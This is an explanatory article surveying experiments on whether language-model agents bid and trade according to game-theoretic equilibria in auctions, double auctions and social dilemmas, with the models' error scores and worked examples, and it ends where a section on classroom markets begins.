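# Do language-model agents play the equilibria of designed institutions? The experimental evidence

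## What it means to play the equilibrium of an institution

Economists use "institution" to mean a set of rules that fixes what participants may do and how their actions determine outcomes and payments. Examples include auctions, stock exchanges, school-assignment schemes, elections and fishing quotas. Economists also use the word "mechanism", especially when someone designed the rules. Designers want to predict how people will behave under the rules. The standard prediction from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, is an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies in which no participant can gain by changing only their own strategy.

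Since 2023 researchers have been testing that forecast on LLM agents. An LLM agent is a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that is given a role, a goal and a set of allowed actions, and that acts repeatedly or with others. These agents now negotiate, set prices and bid under rules that designers wrote for people. If the agents do not play the equilibrium, the designers' reasons for choosing those rules may no longer hold, though in some institutions it would be better if the agents did not play it.

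### How a designer predicts behaviour

A forecast needs five ingredients: who takes part, what each participant knows that the others do not, which actions the rules allow, how the actions turn into an outcome, and what each outcome is worth to each participant. Take a sealed-bid auction for a painting. The bidders take part, each knows privately what the painting is worth to them, the allowed action is a number in an envelope, and the outcome rule gives the painting to the highest number and sets the price. The winner's payoff is the painting's worth minus the price, and everyone else gets zero. The designer then looks for a combination of actions $a^*$ such that, for every participant $i$ and every alternative action $a_i$,

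$$u_i(a_i^*, a_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(a_i, a_{-i}^*),$$

where $u_i$ is the payoff of participant $i$ and $a_{-i}^*$ stands for what all the others do.

Such forecasts differ in how much they demand of participants. The least demanding forecast is that participants will play a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as any alternative no matter what the other participants do. In a majority vote between two options, voting for the option one prefers is dominant because the vote either tips the result toward that option or changes nothing. Economists call an institution strategy-proof when reporting one's true preferences or value is a dominant strategy.

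*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026), a study of LLM agents in auctions and school matching, also uses a stricter notion that the economist Li introduced in 2017. An institution is obviously strategy-proof if, at any point where a participant could first depart from truthful play, the worst outcome of truthful play is at least as good as the best outcome of departing. Suppose the price in a rising-clock auction has reached 20, and a buyer values the item at 30. Leaving now gains the buyer nothing, and staying until the price reaches 30 gains nothing at worst, so the buyer can see that staying is safe without thinking about the other buyers.

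Often no strategy is dominant, and the right action depends on what others are likely to do. In a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, each participant's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies, given only the probabilities of the others' private information. In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid, so bidders bid less than their full value to leave room for profit. Suppose there are three bidders with values spread evenly between 0 and 49, and a bidder with value $v$ expects both rivals to bid two thirds of their values. A bid of $b$ then beats each rival with a probability proportional to $b$, and both with a probability proportional to $b^2$. The expected profit is proportional to $(v-b)\,b^2$, which peaks at $b = 2v/3$. Bidding two thirds of one's value is therefore the best reply to rivals who do the same, and in this equilibrium a bidder who values the item at 30 bids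 20.

The appropriate equilibrium for a game played in stages is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, one that remains an equilibrium from every point of the game. It is found by backward induction, which solves the last stage first and uses the answer to solve the stage before. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing 100 dollars. Ann proposes a split. If Ben refuses, the sum shrinks to 60 dollars and Ben proposes a split. If Ann refuses that, both get nothing. Ben can keep practically all of the 60 in the second round, because Ann does no better by refusing. He will therefore accept 60 or more in the first round, so Ann offers exactly 60 and keeps 40. Subgame perfection rules out equilibria that depend on empty threats. Suppose Ben vows to refuse anything under 80 and Ann believes him. Her offer of 80 is then an ordinary equilibrium, since neither gains by changing strategy alone. But if Ann offered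 70, Ben would do better to accept it than to refuse and get 60, so backward induction rules out this equilibrium.

For markets with many traders, the forecast is usually a competitive equilibrium, the price and quantity at which supply equals demand and all gains from trade are realised. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) set up a small market for LLM agents in which four buyers value a unit at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers have costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. At any price between 65 and 70, three buyers want to buy and three sellers want to sell, and their trades create a surplus of 120 (260 in value minus 140 in costs). This forecast covers prices and quantities but not strategies. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) point out that the efficiency argument assumes the equilibrium without explaining how traders who know only their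 own values would reach it.

### How the experiments work

*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure that most of the field follows in some form. A program draws a random value for each of three bidders. It writes each bidder a prompt containing the auction rules, that bidder's own value and an instruction to place the bid that maximises expected profit. It sends the prompts to the model in separate calls, so that no bidder sees another's value or reasoning. The model must reply with a short plan and an action between fixed markers. A script extracts the action and calculates the winner, the price and the profits without using a language model. The program then repeats the auction with newly drawn values, because a model's answers vary from call to call and a single auction provides little evidence. The study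 included more than 1,000 auctions with over 5,000 bidders based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, and cost less than 400 dollars.

The assigned value comes from laboratory economics. Nobody can observe what a painting is worth to a bidder, so a low bid in a real auction might come from someone bidding below their value or from someone who bids their full value but doesn't much like the painting. Vernon Smith set out a solution in papers of 1976 and 1982, in which the experimenter assigns the value by telling the subject that a token is worth 30 and paying the difference between 30 and the price in cash. The experimenter can then calculate the equilibrium bid and measure how far the actual bid is from it. Experiments with LLM agents assign values in the prompt but pay no cash. The assigned value therefore affects the bid only as far as the model follows the instruction, which makes it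 a weaker influence than money is on a student in a laboratory.

Small decisions in the code matter too. Chupilkin counted unreadable replies as a refusal to trade and lowered any bid above the buyer's value, so no agent could lose money. Struski and colleagues let their traders make losing deals. In the rising-clock auctions of Shah and colleagues, one agent was GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model (one trained to produce a long chain of reasoning before it answers). It stated the dominant strategy outright instead of responding to each price in turn, so the script recorded no bids from the agent that best understood the auction.

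### The same agents under five sets of rules

Chupilkin tested how much the rules of a simulation contribute to its results. The eight traders described above kept the same values, costs and instructions, and only the rules of exchange changed. Four models from 2025 each played ten separate five-period markets under each set of rules. The table shows the percentage of the maximum possible surplus of 120 that the traders realised.

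| Institution | How a trade comes about | All models | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | Everyone submits a sealed offer; code matches the highest bids with the lowest asks | 88.6 | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 |
| Continuous double auction | Traders arrive in random order and accept a standing offer, post one or pass | 71.5 | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 |
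| Posted offers | Sellers post prices; each buyer takes one or passes | 66.5 | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 |
| Posted bids | Buyers post prices; each seller takes one or passes | 66.2 | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 |
| Bilateral bargaining | Random pairs each make one proposal and trade if the proposals overlap | 56.4 | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 |

With the same agents and payoffs, the best and worst institutions differ by 32 points. The rules also affected how the surplus was divided. Buyers took 83.7 per cent of the realised surplus when sellers posted the prices, but only 14.3 per cent when buyers posted them, because the side posting prices tended to make them so attractive to the other side that it gave most of the surplus away. The ranking of models was not stable across institutions either. Gemini 2.5 Flash realised all of the surplus in the call market but about a third in the continuous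 double auction, so testing it in only one of the two would have been misleading.

Part of the call market's success is probably due to the code rather than the agents, since the clearing rule matches buyers with sellers and the agents only have to name a price they would accept. Each institution also combines several features. Moving from sealed offers to a continuous double auction changes both the order of moves and what each trader can see, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. Nor does it test the effect of memory, because agents under all five rules saw the same kind of public record of earlier periods. Because the experiment used one set of values and ten markets in each cell, the exact percentages are less reliable than the size of the spread among them.

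### Three yardsticks

Researchers score LLM agents against three standards that are easy to confuse: how closely the agents' play matches theory, how closely it matches the play of human subjects, and whether the institution achieves what its designer wanted.

The first two can lead to opposite conclusions. Shah and colleagues measured the average distance between bids and equilibrium bids in first-price auctions, as a percentage of the average equilibrium bid. The figure was about 24.8 per cent for people, which they reconstructed from published laboratory results, 24.1 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.08 per cent for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini is a poor stand-in for human bidders because it bids almost exactly as theory predicts.

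The third standard is whether a market of agents produces the same results as it does with people, which is what Struski and colleagues mean when they ask whether agents are "aligned" with a market institution. Performance by this standard can also differ from closeness to theory. Among Chupilkin's five markets, bilateral bargaining had the completed-trade prices nearest to the competitive range, but its traders realised the smallest share of the surplus because so many profitable trades never happened.

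Whether a designer should want equilibrium play depends on the institution. In a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, bidding truthfully is the dominant strategy and also what the designer wants, since it gives the item to whoever values it most. In another institution, four people each hold 10 dollars and can put any part of it into a common pot, which the organiser multiplies by 1.6 and divides equally. Each dollar contributed returns 40 cents to the contributor, so keeping everything is dominant. If all four keep everything, they end with 10 dollars each, whereas they would have 16 each if they all contributed everything. The equilibrium is therefore free-riding, which means benefiting from what others contribute while contributing little or nothing, and it is the outcome the designer wants to avoid. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When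 Identity Overrides Incentives*, accordingly use equilibrium to diagnose whether agents follow the payoffs, without implying that they should.

A change that increases equilibrium play can also reduce socially best choices. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) covers several games, including the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. The prisoner's dilemma is a two-person version of the same trap, in which each player does better by defecting although both would gain from cooperating. In Chicken, both players want to stand firm, but disaster follows if both do. Adding explicit numerical payoffs to the stories raised equilibrium play in these games by 7.7 percentage points on average across 14 models and lowered the share of socially best choices by 10.6 points.

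### What a departure may mean

An agent can miss an equilibrium because it miscalculates the strategy or because it fails to carry it out. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) separates these two steps. In its game, Row wins more by matching the other player's choice, and Column wins more by mismatching. A predictable player can be exploited, so in equilibrium both choose at random, each with probabilities that keep the *other* indifferent between actions. If Row's prize for matching on "Top" rises to eight times the base prize, Column should play the matching action only one time in eight, while Row should still play Top half the time.

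All six models that Foster tested with reasoning switched on, among them Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, played Top in at least 95 per cent of replies. Human subjects in the original experiment did so 96 per cent of the time. Foster read a sample of 16 replies from Google's Gemma 4, and in all of them the model computed the equilibrium mix but then reasoned its way to a single action. In a separate task he told the models which probabilities to use, and they still nearly always picked the likelier option. Giving them a tool that supplies random numbers cut the average error in that task from between 15 and 19 percentage points to 3 or less. The models could therefore follow a mix when they had the tool, but in the game some often didn't use it. Gemma 4 drew a random number in only 7 per cent of its decisions when Row's prize was high.

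An agent may also pursue something other than its assigned payoff. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found risk aversion in all twelve models they examined, to differing degrees. In a first-price auction, it is reasonable for a risk-averse bidder to bid above the two-thirds rule to improve its chance of winning, but this counts as a mistake under the usual benchmark. Assigned roles can have a stronger effect. Manoranjan and Gaikwad gave four agents the roles of an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen, in scenarios where the payoffs favoured polluting. When the prompts described each role's motives, the agents almost never reached the polluting equilibrium, even if the prompts also included the full payoff table. When the prompts showed the payoffs without the descriptions, the two Qwen models reached it in 65 to 90 per cent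 of cases, while the Llama and Mistral models still did not. These models were small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and larger ones may respond to roles differently.

Where no strategy is dominant, a good reply to a mistaken belief about the other players looks like an error. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tried to distinguish the two in three open-weight models. They trained simple statistical predictors, called probes, to recover facts such as the opponent's strategy from a model's internal activations. The probes were usually more accurate than the model's own verbal answers, and acting optimally on what they recovered would have raised payoffs in about 95 per cent of games. This suggests that much of the loss arises after the belief has formed. The evidence is not conclusive, because a probe can show that information is present in the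 activations but not that the model can use it when choosing.

Agreement with theory can also mislead, because famous games and their solutions are common in the training data. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had models play the prisoner's dilemma for 50 rounds. Llama-3-8B cooperated in 2 per cent of rounds, which is almost exactly equilibrium play. The researchers then dropped the game's name and presented the same payoffs as a neutral task. Cooperation rose to 51 per cent on average, with wide variation between runs, so the model's earlier play had come from recognising the game rather than from the payoffs.

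Three larger models in the same study cooperated in every round when the actions were called Cooperate and Defect. When the labels were changed to Circle and Square, their cooperation rates fell to between 36 and 52 per cent. Labels influence people too. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) cites an experiment by Liberman, Samuels and Ross in which cooperation in the same dilemma depended on whether its name suggested a community or a market. But LLM agents also react to changes that should carry no meaning. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that cooperation in a repeated game shifted when only the scale of the payoffs changed, which in theory leaves the game the same.

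What the agents write before they act may not reliably show which of these explanations applies. Zhu and colleagues ran auctions with four models from 2024 and 2025. Laying out the possible payoffs case by case roughly halved the distance from truthful bids, but the agents' short written plans showed no matching gain in signs of strategic understanding. Other prompts changed the plans without improving the bids.

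## Single-item auctions with sealed bids and rising clocks

Single-item auctions are a convenient test of LLM agents because theory gives an exact bid for every value, and economists have run the same auctions with paid human subjects for decades. Most of the evidence comes from three formats. In first-price and second-price auctions, bidders submit sealed bids, and the winner pays the highest or second-highest bid, respectively. In an ascending-clock auction, a displayed price rises in small steps, and at each step every remaining bidder chooses to stay or to leave for good. The last remaining bidder wins and pays the price at which the final rival dropped out.

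### What theory tells bidders to do

Suppose a bidder in a second-price auction values the item at 30. Only the highest rival bid affects the bidder's best choice. If it is 22, the bidder wins by bidding 30, pays 22 and earns 8. Any other bid above 22 also earns the bidder 8, and any bid below 22 earns nothing. If the highest rival bid is 36, the bidder earns nothing by bidding 30 or any other amount below 36, and loses 6 by bidding above 36 and winning. If the highest rival bid is exactly 30, winning and losing both earn zero. No bid ever does better than 30, so bidding one's value is dominant. This is because the bidder's own bid affects whether they win but not the price they pay, which is set by the highest rival bid.

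In a first-price auction, the two-thirds rule for three bidders is one case of a general formula. With $n$ bidders whose independent values are spread evenly from zero upwards, a bid of $b$ has to beat $n-1$ rivals instead of two, so expected profit is proportional to $(v-b)\,b^{n-1}$. This peaks where $(n-1)(v-b) = b$, which gives

$$b^*(v) = \frac{n-1}{n}\,v.$$

A bidder with a value of 40 should bid 20 against one rival, 32 against four and 36 against nine.

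The dominant strategy in the clock auction is to stay until the price reaches one's value and then leave. This is equivalent to bidding one's value in the second-price auction and leads to the same winner and price, but only the clock auction is obviously strategy-proof. Suppose a bidder who values the item at 30 considers a sealed bid of 25. The worst result of bidding 30 is a profit of zero, while the best result of bidding 25 is winning for almost nothing, a profit of nearly 30. Comparing these two results doesn't show that bidding 30 is better, so the bidder has to go through the rivals' possible bids one at a time, as above. The bidder doesn't have to do this in the clock auction, because staying in below one's value can never turn out worse than leaving. Li found in 2017 that people play much more truthfully in the clock auction than in the sealed-bid auction.

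### Five models in seven auctions

In the September 2026 version of their study, Shah and colleagues tested whether LLM agents show the same pattern. They used three large models without extended reasoning (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash), the reasoning model GPT-5-mini, and the small open-weight model Llama-3-8B. Each auction had three bidders, all running on the same model.

The seven settings differ in the rules and in how the program draws values. With independent private values, each bidder's value is a separate draw. With affiliated private values, it is the sum of a shared part and a personal part, so a bidder with a high value should expect rivals to have high values too. With common values, the item is worth the same unknown amount to everyone, and each bidder sees only a noisy estimate, or signal, of it. The clock auction has an open version, in which bidders learn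 when a rival leaves, and a closed version, in which they don't.

Shah and colleagues score every setting by the average gap between the bid $b$ and the equilibrium bid $b^*$, as a percentage of the average equilibrium bid:

$$\Delta = 100 \cdot \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|b - b^*|}{\mathbb{E}\,[b^*]}.$$

Overbids and underbids do not cancel.

The human scores are less direct because published auction experiments seldom include individual bids, only summary figures. Li, for example, reports that about half of second-price bidders played the dominant strategy and about 40 per cent overbid. For the private-value settings, Shah and colleagues fitted a simple model of bidding to each set of summary figures, simulated bids from it and scored those bids. They then redrew the uncertain parameters 2,000 times to see how much each human score varied. The table gives the scores, with a dash where a language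 model produced eight usable bids or fewer.

| Auction | Values | People | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Common | 47.6 | 30.2 | 59.5 | 54.1 | 60.0 | 53.7 |
| First-price | Independent | 24.8 | 0.1 | 27.1 | 24.1 | 27.6 | 38.2 |
| Second-price | Common | 18.2 | 14.8 | 30.9 | 27.2 | 40.6 | 32.3 |
| Second-price | Affiliated | 9.3 | 1.4 | 8.0 | 9.6 | 10.7 | 53.1 |
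| Closed clock | Affiliated | 5.8 | – | 1.3 | – | 0.5 | – |
| Second-price | Independent | 5.6 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 54.9 |
| Open clock | Affiliated | 3.5 | – | – | 5.7 | 0.8 | – |

The models' errors do not match human errors in size. No model's score falls within the plausible human range in more than two of the five private-value settings. GPT-5-mini plays close to equilibrium in all the sealed private-value auctions, while Llama-3-8B is far from equilibrium in every setting.

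In the first-price auction, people and the three large non-reasoning models all tend to bid above the equilibrium. In the second-price auction, most of the models err in the opposite direction from people. Kagel and Levin's laboratory subjects bid above their value 67 per cent of the time and below it only 6 per cent. When the models missed their value by more than 2 per cent, GPT-4o bid too low 81 per cent of the time, Llama-3-8B 94 per cent and Gemini every time. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly bid too high, as people do. With affiliated values, GPT-4o's score (10.7) is close to the human one (9.3), but 92 per cent of its misses are underbids, while 80 per cent of the human misses are overbids. Since the second-highest bid sets the price, a seller who used GPT-4o to forecast revenue from human bidders would probably guess too low.

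A bidder can make a large bidding error and lose little money. For example, suppose a bidder who values the item at \$30 faces two truthful rivals with values between \$0 and \$49. Bidding \$27 instead of \$30 changes the result only if the higher rival bid falls between those amounts, which happens in about 7 per cent of auctions. The error reduces the bidder's expected profit of about \$3.75 per auction by about 10 cents. The scores therefore measure how well an agent follows the theory, not how much it loses by departing from it.

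The three large non-reasoning models do share the human order of difficulty. They bid worse in first-price auctions than in second-price ones, and better with a clock than with sealed bids wherever there are enough clock bids to judge. For GPT-4o, eight of the ten pairs of private-value settings are in the human order. GPT-5-mini makes too few errors to rank, and the order is reversed for Llama-3-8B. The comparison covers only four or five settings per model, and the clock result for Claude and Gemini comes from 46 bids each. When Shah and colleagues changed GPT-4o's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, it still bid worse in first-price auctions than in second-price ones, but the order of the two closest settings changed.

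In an early study from 2023, Chen and colleagues placed LLM agents in a multi-round auction environment called AucArena and found substantial departures from optimal play. Shah and colleagues now make a narrower claim for LLM agents than they first did. In the first version of their study, *Evidence from the Synthetic Laboratory* (2024), they used GPT-4 and emphasised how many traits the agents shared with human bidders. As late as July 2025, Shah, Zhu and colleagues summarised their results as agreeing with the experimental literature across the classic formats. In the current version, they recommend LLM agents only for comparing designs and advise against using them to predict how far or in which direction people will err.

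GPT-4o did not improve with practice. In a separate test, it bid in 15 successive sealed-bid auctions with a record of earlier values, bids and profits in its prompt. Its average first-price error was 25.2 per cent in both the first five rounds and the last five.

### Rising clocks and helpful descriptions

Zhu and colleagues looked more closely at why the clock helps. They ran second-price auctions with independent values from \$0 to \$49, using the same three large models and Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B. With sealed bids, Gemma bid \$5.3 below its value on average, GPT-4o \$3.3, Gemini \$1.6 and Claude \$0.5. With a closed clock, these figures fell to \$0.3, \$0.5, \$1.2 and \$0.1, respectively. Claude's sealed bids were typically off by about \$2, but its overbids and underbids partly cancelled in the average.

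Bidders learned nothing from the clock about their own values or about when rivals left, so the improvement must come from the form of the decision. Which part of the form is responsible is less clear. A clock removes the need to compare cases, but it also lets bidders answer yes or no to a concrete price instead of naming a number. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch separated some of these features in a 2022 experiment with people. Seeing the clock and hearing when rivals dropped out both improved bidding, while deciding step by step had no significant effect of its own. Obvious strategy-proofness may therefore be only part of the explanation for LLM agents too.

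Shah and colleagues kept the sealed bid but described it to agents as an automatic exit price in a simulated rising-price auction. GPT-4o's error fell from 11.8 to 6.2 per cent, and Gemma's from 26.3 to 13.5. Claude's fell only from 8.1 to 7.1, and its share of nearly truthful bids dropped from 28 to 7 per cent, because its errors changed from a mix to slight underbidding in almost every case. Gemini's error rose from 5.0 to 9.3 per cent. Shah and colleagues point out that Gemini was already the closest to truthful and had little to gain, which would explain a lack of improvement but not why its error nearly doubled.

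Other descriptions helped without mentioning a clock. Zhu and colleagues tested 20 changes to the wording and measured the average distance between bid and value, which was about \$3.20 under the standard rules. It fell to \$1.29 with a "payoff tree" prompt, which sets out two paths. A bidder whose bid beats the others wins and pays the second-highest bid, and any other bidder pays nothing. The prompt adds that the bid determines the path but not the price. A shorter "payoff safety" prompt, which states only that the bid decides whether the bidder wins and not what they pay, reduced the average distance to \$1.95. Similar hints also reduced the misreporting of preferences in a scheme that assigns students to schools.

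The evidence for the effects of these two prompts is moderate. Each effect is significant when tested as one of the study's four main comparisons, but not at the 5 per cent level after correcting for all 20 changes. Neither is significant in a stricter test that treats the four models as the only independent observations.

Asking agents to reason more did not substantially reduce their bidding errors. A prompt that told them to consider the worst case for each possible bid left the average error almost unchanged, at \$3.07. Asking them to predict what the other bidders would do raised the error from \$3.16 to \$3.93. A dominant strategy is best whatever rivals do, but agents who thought about their rivals tended to shade their bids further. Telling agents to be risk-averse raised the error to \$4.71, although truthful bidding is dominant whatever a bidder's attitude to risk. When told to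 seek risk, Claude bid \$8.40 above its value on average.

One prompt about the other bidders did reduce the average error, from \$3.16 to \$2.13, though this effect was also not significant in the stricter test. The models were told that everyone is rational, that everyone knows this, and so on without end, and were then asked whether all rational bidders would converge on some strategy. Unlike the harmful prompt, which invited a forecast, this one pointed towards a single answer.

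### The plans behind the bids

Each agent in these experiments wrote a short plan before bidding, and Zhu and colleagues collected 21,990 of these plans. The most common plan in the second-price auction was to bid a little below value to keep a profit margin. That is sensible in a first-price auction, but in a second-price auction it gives up profitable wins and gains nothing.

The older models seem to apply this rule of thumb whatever the auction. GPT-4o's plans included bidding below its value in 66 per cent of cases for first-price auctions, 68 per cent for second-price auctions and 60 per cent for third-price auctions. In a third-price auction, the winner pays the third-highest bid and the equilibrium is to bid *above* one's value. GPT-4o's actual bids averaged between 82 and 88 per cent of its value under all three rules.

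When a plan named an amount, the agent almost always bid that amount, with correlations between 0.97 and 0.99 for the four models. Mistakes in the bids were therefore usually already in the plans. The largest errors came from plans that didn't tie the bid to the agent's value. Three quarters of Gemma's plans were of this kind, and most of those described the bid as cautious or conservative.

But the prompts that improved the bids did not visibly improve the plans. None of the 600 plans written after the payoff-safety prompt repeated its central point, and agents stated the payment rule correctly no more often than before. The worst-case prompt raised the share of plans discussing the worst case from 2 to 43 per cent, but the bids stayed about the same. Anyone who read only the plans would have judged the worst-case prompt a success and missed the effect of the payoff-safety prompt.

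The agents' understanding may still have changed. Zhu and colleagues scored the plans by searching for key phrases, and the plans were typically only 68 words long, so an agent could have used the hint without writing it down. When a second language model classified a sample of plans into broad types, it agreed with the phrase search on 64 per cent of them.

Small reasoning models may go wrong at a different step. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) studies small open-weight models choosing among possible bids. It finds that the models pass over the best option in their own written reasoning and lean towards the highest bid, and that arithmetic errors are not the main source of lost value.

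### Stronger models and a reworded rule

Zhu and colleagues chose their four main models partly because those models still made mistakes. They also tested four others, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, whose average error was 3 cents under the standard description of the second-price auction. Many of these models' plans contained a formal argument that truthful bidding is dominant, and the helpful prompts had almost nothing left to improve.

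A different description of the same rule brought the problem back for two of the models. In this version, a bidder's "price to win" was the highest bid placed by any other player, and a bidder who bid more than that won and paid that price. This is the second-price rule without the words "second-highest". GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were unaffected. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error rose from \$0.12 to \$2.24. Claude Sonnet 5 went from bidding exactly its value to missing it by \$8.70 on average. In 145 plans, most of them written under this description, Sonnet 5 correctly derived the equilibrium of a *first-price* auction, instead of the second-price auction it was in, and bid accordingly.

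The same rewording had little effect on the four older models. Their average error went from \$3.20 to \$3.55, a difference that chance could easily explain. Gonczarowski and colleagues likewise found no reliable effect of a similar description on people. The stronger models had more room to get worse because they started out bidding truthfully. Near-perfect play under one description of an auction is therefore weak evidence that a model will play well under another. A simple check for a designer is to test several wordings of the rule.

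### Closing times in an online auction

The way an online auction closes can affect when people bid. On eBay, a buyer enters a maximum bid, and the site raises the standing bid only as far as needed to keep that buyer in the lead. This resembles a second-price auction, but it ends at a fixed time. Many buyers wait until the last moment, a practice called sniping, so that rivals have no time to respond. Roth and Ockenfels found much less sniping in Amazon's early auctions, which extended the deadline when a late bid arrived.

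Shah and colleagues built a simplified version with three GPT-4o bidders, private values between \$0 and \$99 and ten bidding periods. The agents took turns deciding whether to raise their maximum bids in each period except the last, when they all decided at once. With a fixed close, the winner placed the decisive bid in the last scheduled period in 19 of 30 auctions (63 per cent). Under a rule that extended the auction after a late change of leader, the decisive bid came in that period in only 2 of 30 (7 per cent), and the median decisive bid came around the middle of the auction.

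The difference in results between the two rules is large and in the same direction as on the real sites. It can't be used to estimate the size of the difference on eBay, because nobody has run this ten-period auction with people, and a last period lasting a tenth of the auction is not much like the last few seconds of a week-long sale. The test also used only one model.

### Common values and the winner's curse

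In a common-value auction, bidders cannot rely on truthful bidding alone because nobody knows what the item is worth. The bidder with the most optimistic estimate tends to win, and pays too much if they have not allowed for this. Economists call this overpayment the winner's curse.

*Cursed Rationalizability* (2026), a theory paper, discusses an example that Avery and Kagel tested with people in 1997. Two bidders compete in a second-price auction for an item worth the sum of two numbers, each drawn uniformly between 1 and 4. Each bidder sees one of the numbers. Suppose you see a 2. The other number averages 2.5, so the item seems to be worth 4.5 and you bid that. Your rival reasons the same way and bids 2.5 plus their own number, $y$. You win only if $y$ is below 2, and you then pay $y + 2.5$ for an item worth $y + 2$, a loss of 0.5 every time.

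The mistake is to ignore that you win only when the other number is low. In equilibrium each bidder bids twice their own number. If your number is 2, you bid 4, win when $y$ is below 2, pay $2y$ and always make a profit. Inexperienced human bidders make the naive bid more often than experienced ones.

The winner's curse is usually worse under first-price rules, because the winner pays their own inflated bid instead of the runner-up's lower one. All five models in the study by Shah and colleagues made larger errors in first-price auctions than in second-price ones, as people do. GPT-5-mini, which was almost perfect with private values, had an error score of 30.2 in the first-price auction and 14.8 in the second-price auction.

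More bidders should make the problem worse, since the highest of seven estimates is usually further from the truth than the highest of four. In first-price auctions with GPT-4o, the winner lost \$2.54 on average with four bidders and \$5.55 with seven. With seven, no winner made a profit. In the second-price version, the winner gained \$1.30 on average with four bidders and lost \$2.83 with seven. In Kagel and Levin's 1986 experiments, people's losses under first-price rules also grew, from \$1.68 with four bidders to \$3.68 with seven.

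However, the parameters that Shah and colleagues report suggest that the agents also made a cruder mistake. The item's true value lay between \$20 and \$29, each signal could be up to \$20 too high or too low, and the prompts were written to state both ranges. Any signal between \$9 and \$40 is then equally likely at every possible true value. Such a signal gives no information about the value, so a careful bidder would ignore it and treat the item as worth \$24.50 on average. If the seven-bidder auctions used these ranges, an average loss of \$5.55 means that winners paid about \$30 on average, more than the item could be worth. An agent can avoid this by bidding no more than the stated maximum, without reasoning about what winning implies.

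This also makes GPT-5-mini's scores hard to interpret. The study takes its first-price equilibrium formula from the laboratory literature. That formula applies to signals well inside the range of possible values, and with so much noise, no signals fall there, so some of the measured gap may come from the benchmark.

### Bidding against LLM agents

If LLM agents overbid, their human rivals may need a different strategy. *How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium*, a 2026 study of common-value auctions, had ChatGPT and DeepSeek agents bid against computer programs that stood in for human bidders. Some of these programs played the equilibrium. The LLM agents shaded their bids somewhat, but at high valuations they still bid aggressively enough to suffer the winner's curse. Against them, the equilibrium bid was sometimes not the best reply. More bidders and greater uncertainty about the value weakened the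 equilibrium bid further.

The two-number example shows how this can happen. The equilibrium bid is right only against a rival who also plays the equilibrium. Suppose your rival is naive and bids $y + 2.5$ instead. If you see a 2 and bid the equilibrium 4, you win only when $y$ is below 1.5, and each time you pay 0.5 more than the item is worth. You would do better to bid so low that you never win. If you see a 3, every win earns you 0.5, so you should bid high enough to win every time instead of stopping at the equilibrium 6.

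Feedback on past results reduced the winner's curse for the LLM agents in this study, whereas GPT-4o had shown no learning over 15 rounds with private values. The models and auctions differ, so either could explain the contrast. The auction may matter because a common-value winner who overpays sees a clear loss, while a bidder who shades in a second-price auction only misses an occasional profit.

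Because programs played the human side, the study can't show how people would respond. In *Bidding against the machine*, Drichoutis (2026) registered an experiment that puts real people in second-price auctions with varying numbers of bots. Truthful bidding is a dominant strategy in these auctions whether the rivals are people or bots, so the null hypothesis is that the bots don't affect people's bids. If they do, Drichoutis predicts that bids will become more dispersed as the number of bots increases.

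## Double auctions and the competitive price

In a double auction, buyers and sellers both name prices, whereas in a single-item auction buyers compete for one seller's item. Most major stock exchanges and many commodity and electricity markets are double auctions. In laboratory double auctions, human traders usually end up close to the competitive price even though none of them knows what it is. Markets of LLM agents have so far done worse, mostly because the agents miss profitable trades.

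### The rules and the predicted price

A continuous double auction displays the highest price any buyer currently offers (the standing bid) and the lowest price any seller asks (the standing ask). The gap between them is the spread. Suppose the bid stands at \$1.50 and the ask at \$2.40. The next buyer can raise the bid to \$1.70 and wait, or cross the spread by offering \$2.40 or more, which buys the item immediately for \$2.40. An offer of \$1.40 has no effect. Sellers face the same choices in reverse.

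Nobody announces a market price, but an experimenter can calculate one from the traders' reservation prices, meaning the most each buyer will pay and the least each seller will accept. In their main experiment with LLM agents, Struski and colleagues used 11 buyers with reservation prices of \$0.75, \$1.00 and so on to \$3.25, and 11 sellers with the same reservation prices. At a price of \$2.50, eight sellers would sell but only four buyers would buy, so the sellers left over have a reason to ask for less. At \$1.50, there are eight willing buyers and four willing sellers, which pushes the price up. At \$2.00, there are six of each, so the competitive equilibrium is six trades at \$2.00.

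The six buyers value their units at \$15.75 in total and the six sellers' costs come to \$8.25, so the largest possible surplus is \$7.50. Efficiency is the share of this surplus that the traders realise. More trades do not necessarily raise it. The sixth trade adds nothing, because its buyer and seller both have a reservation price of \$2.00. If every buyer traded with the seller whose cost equalled the buyer's value, there would be 11 trades and no surplus.

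### Smith's classroom markets

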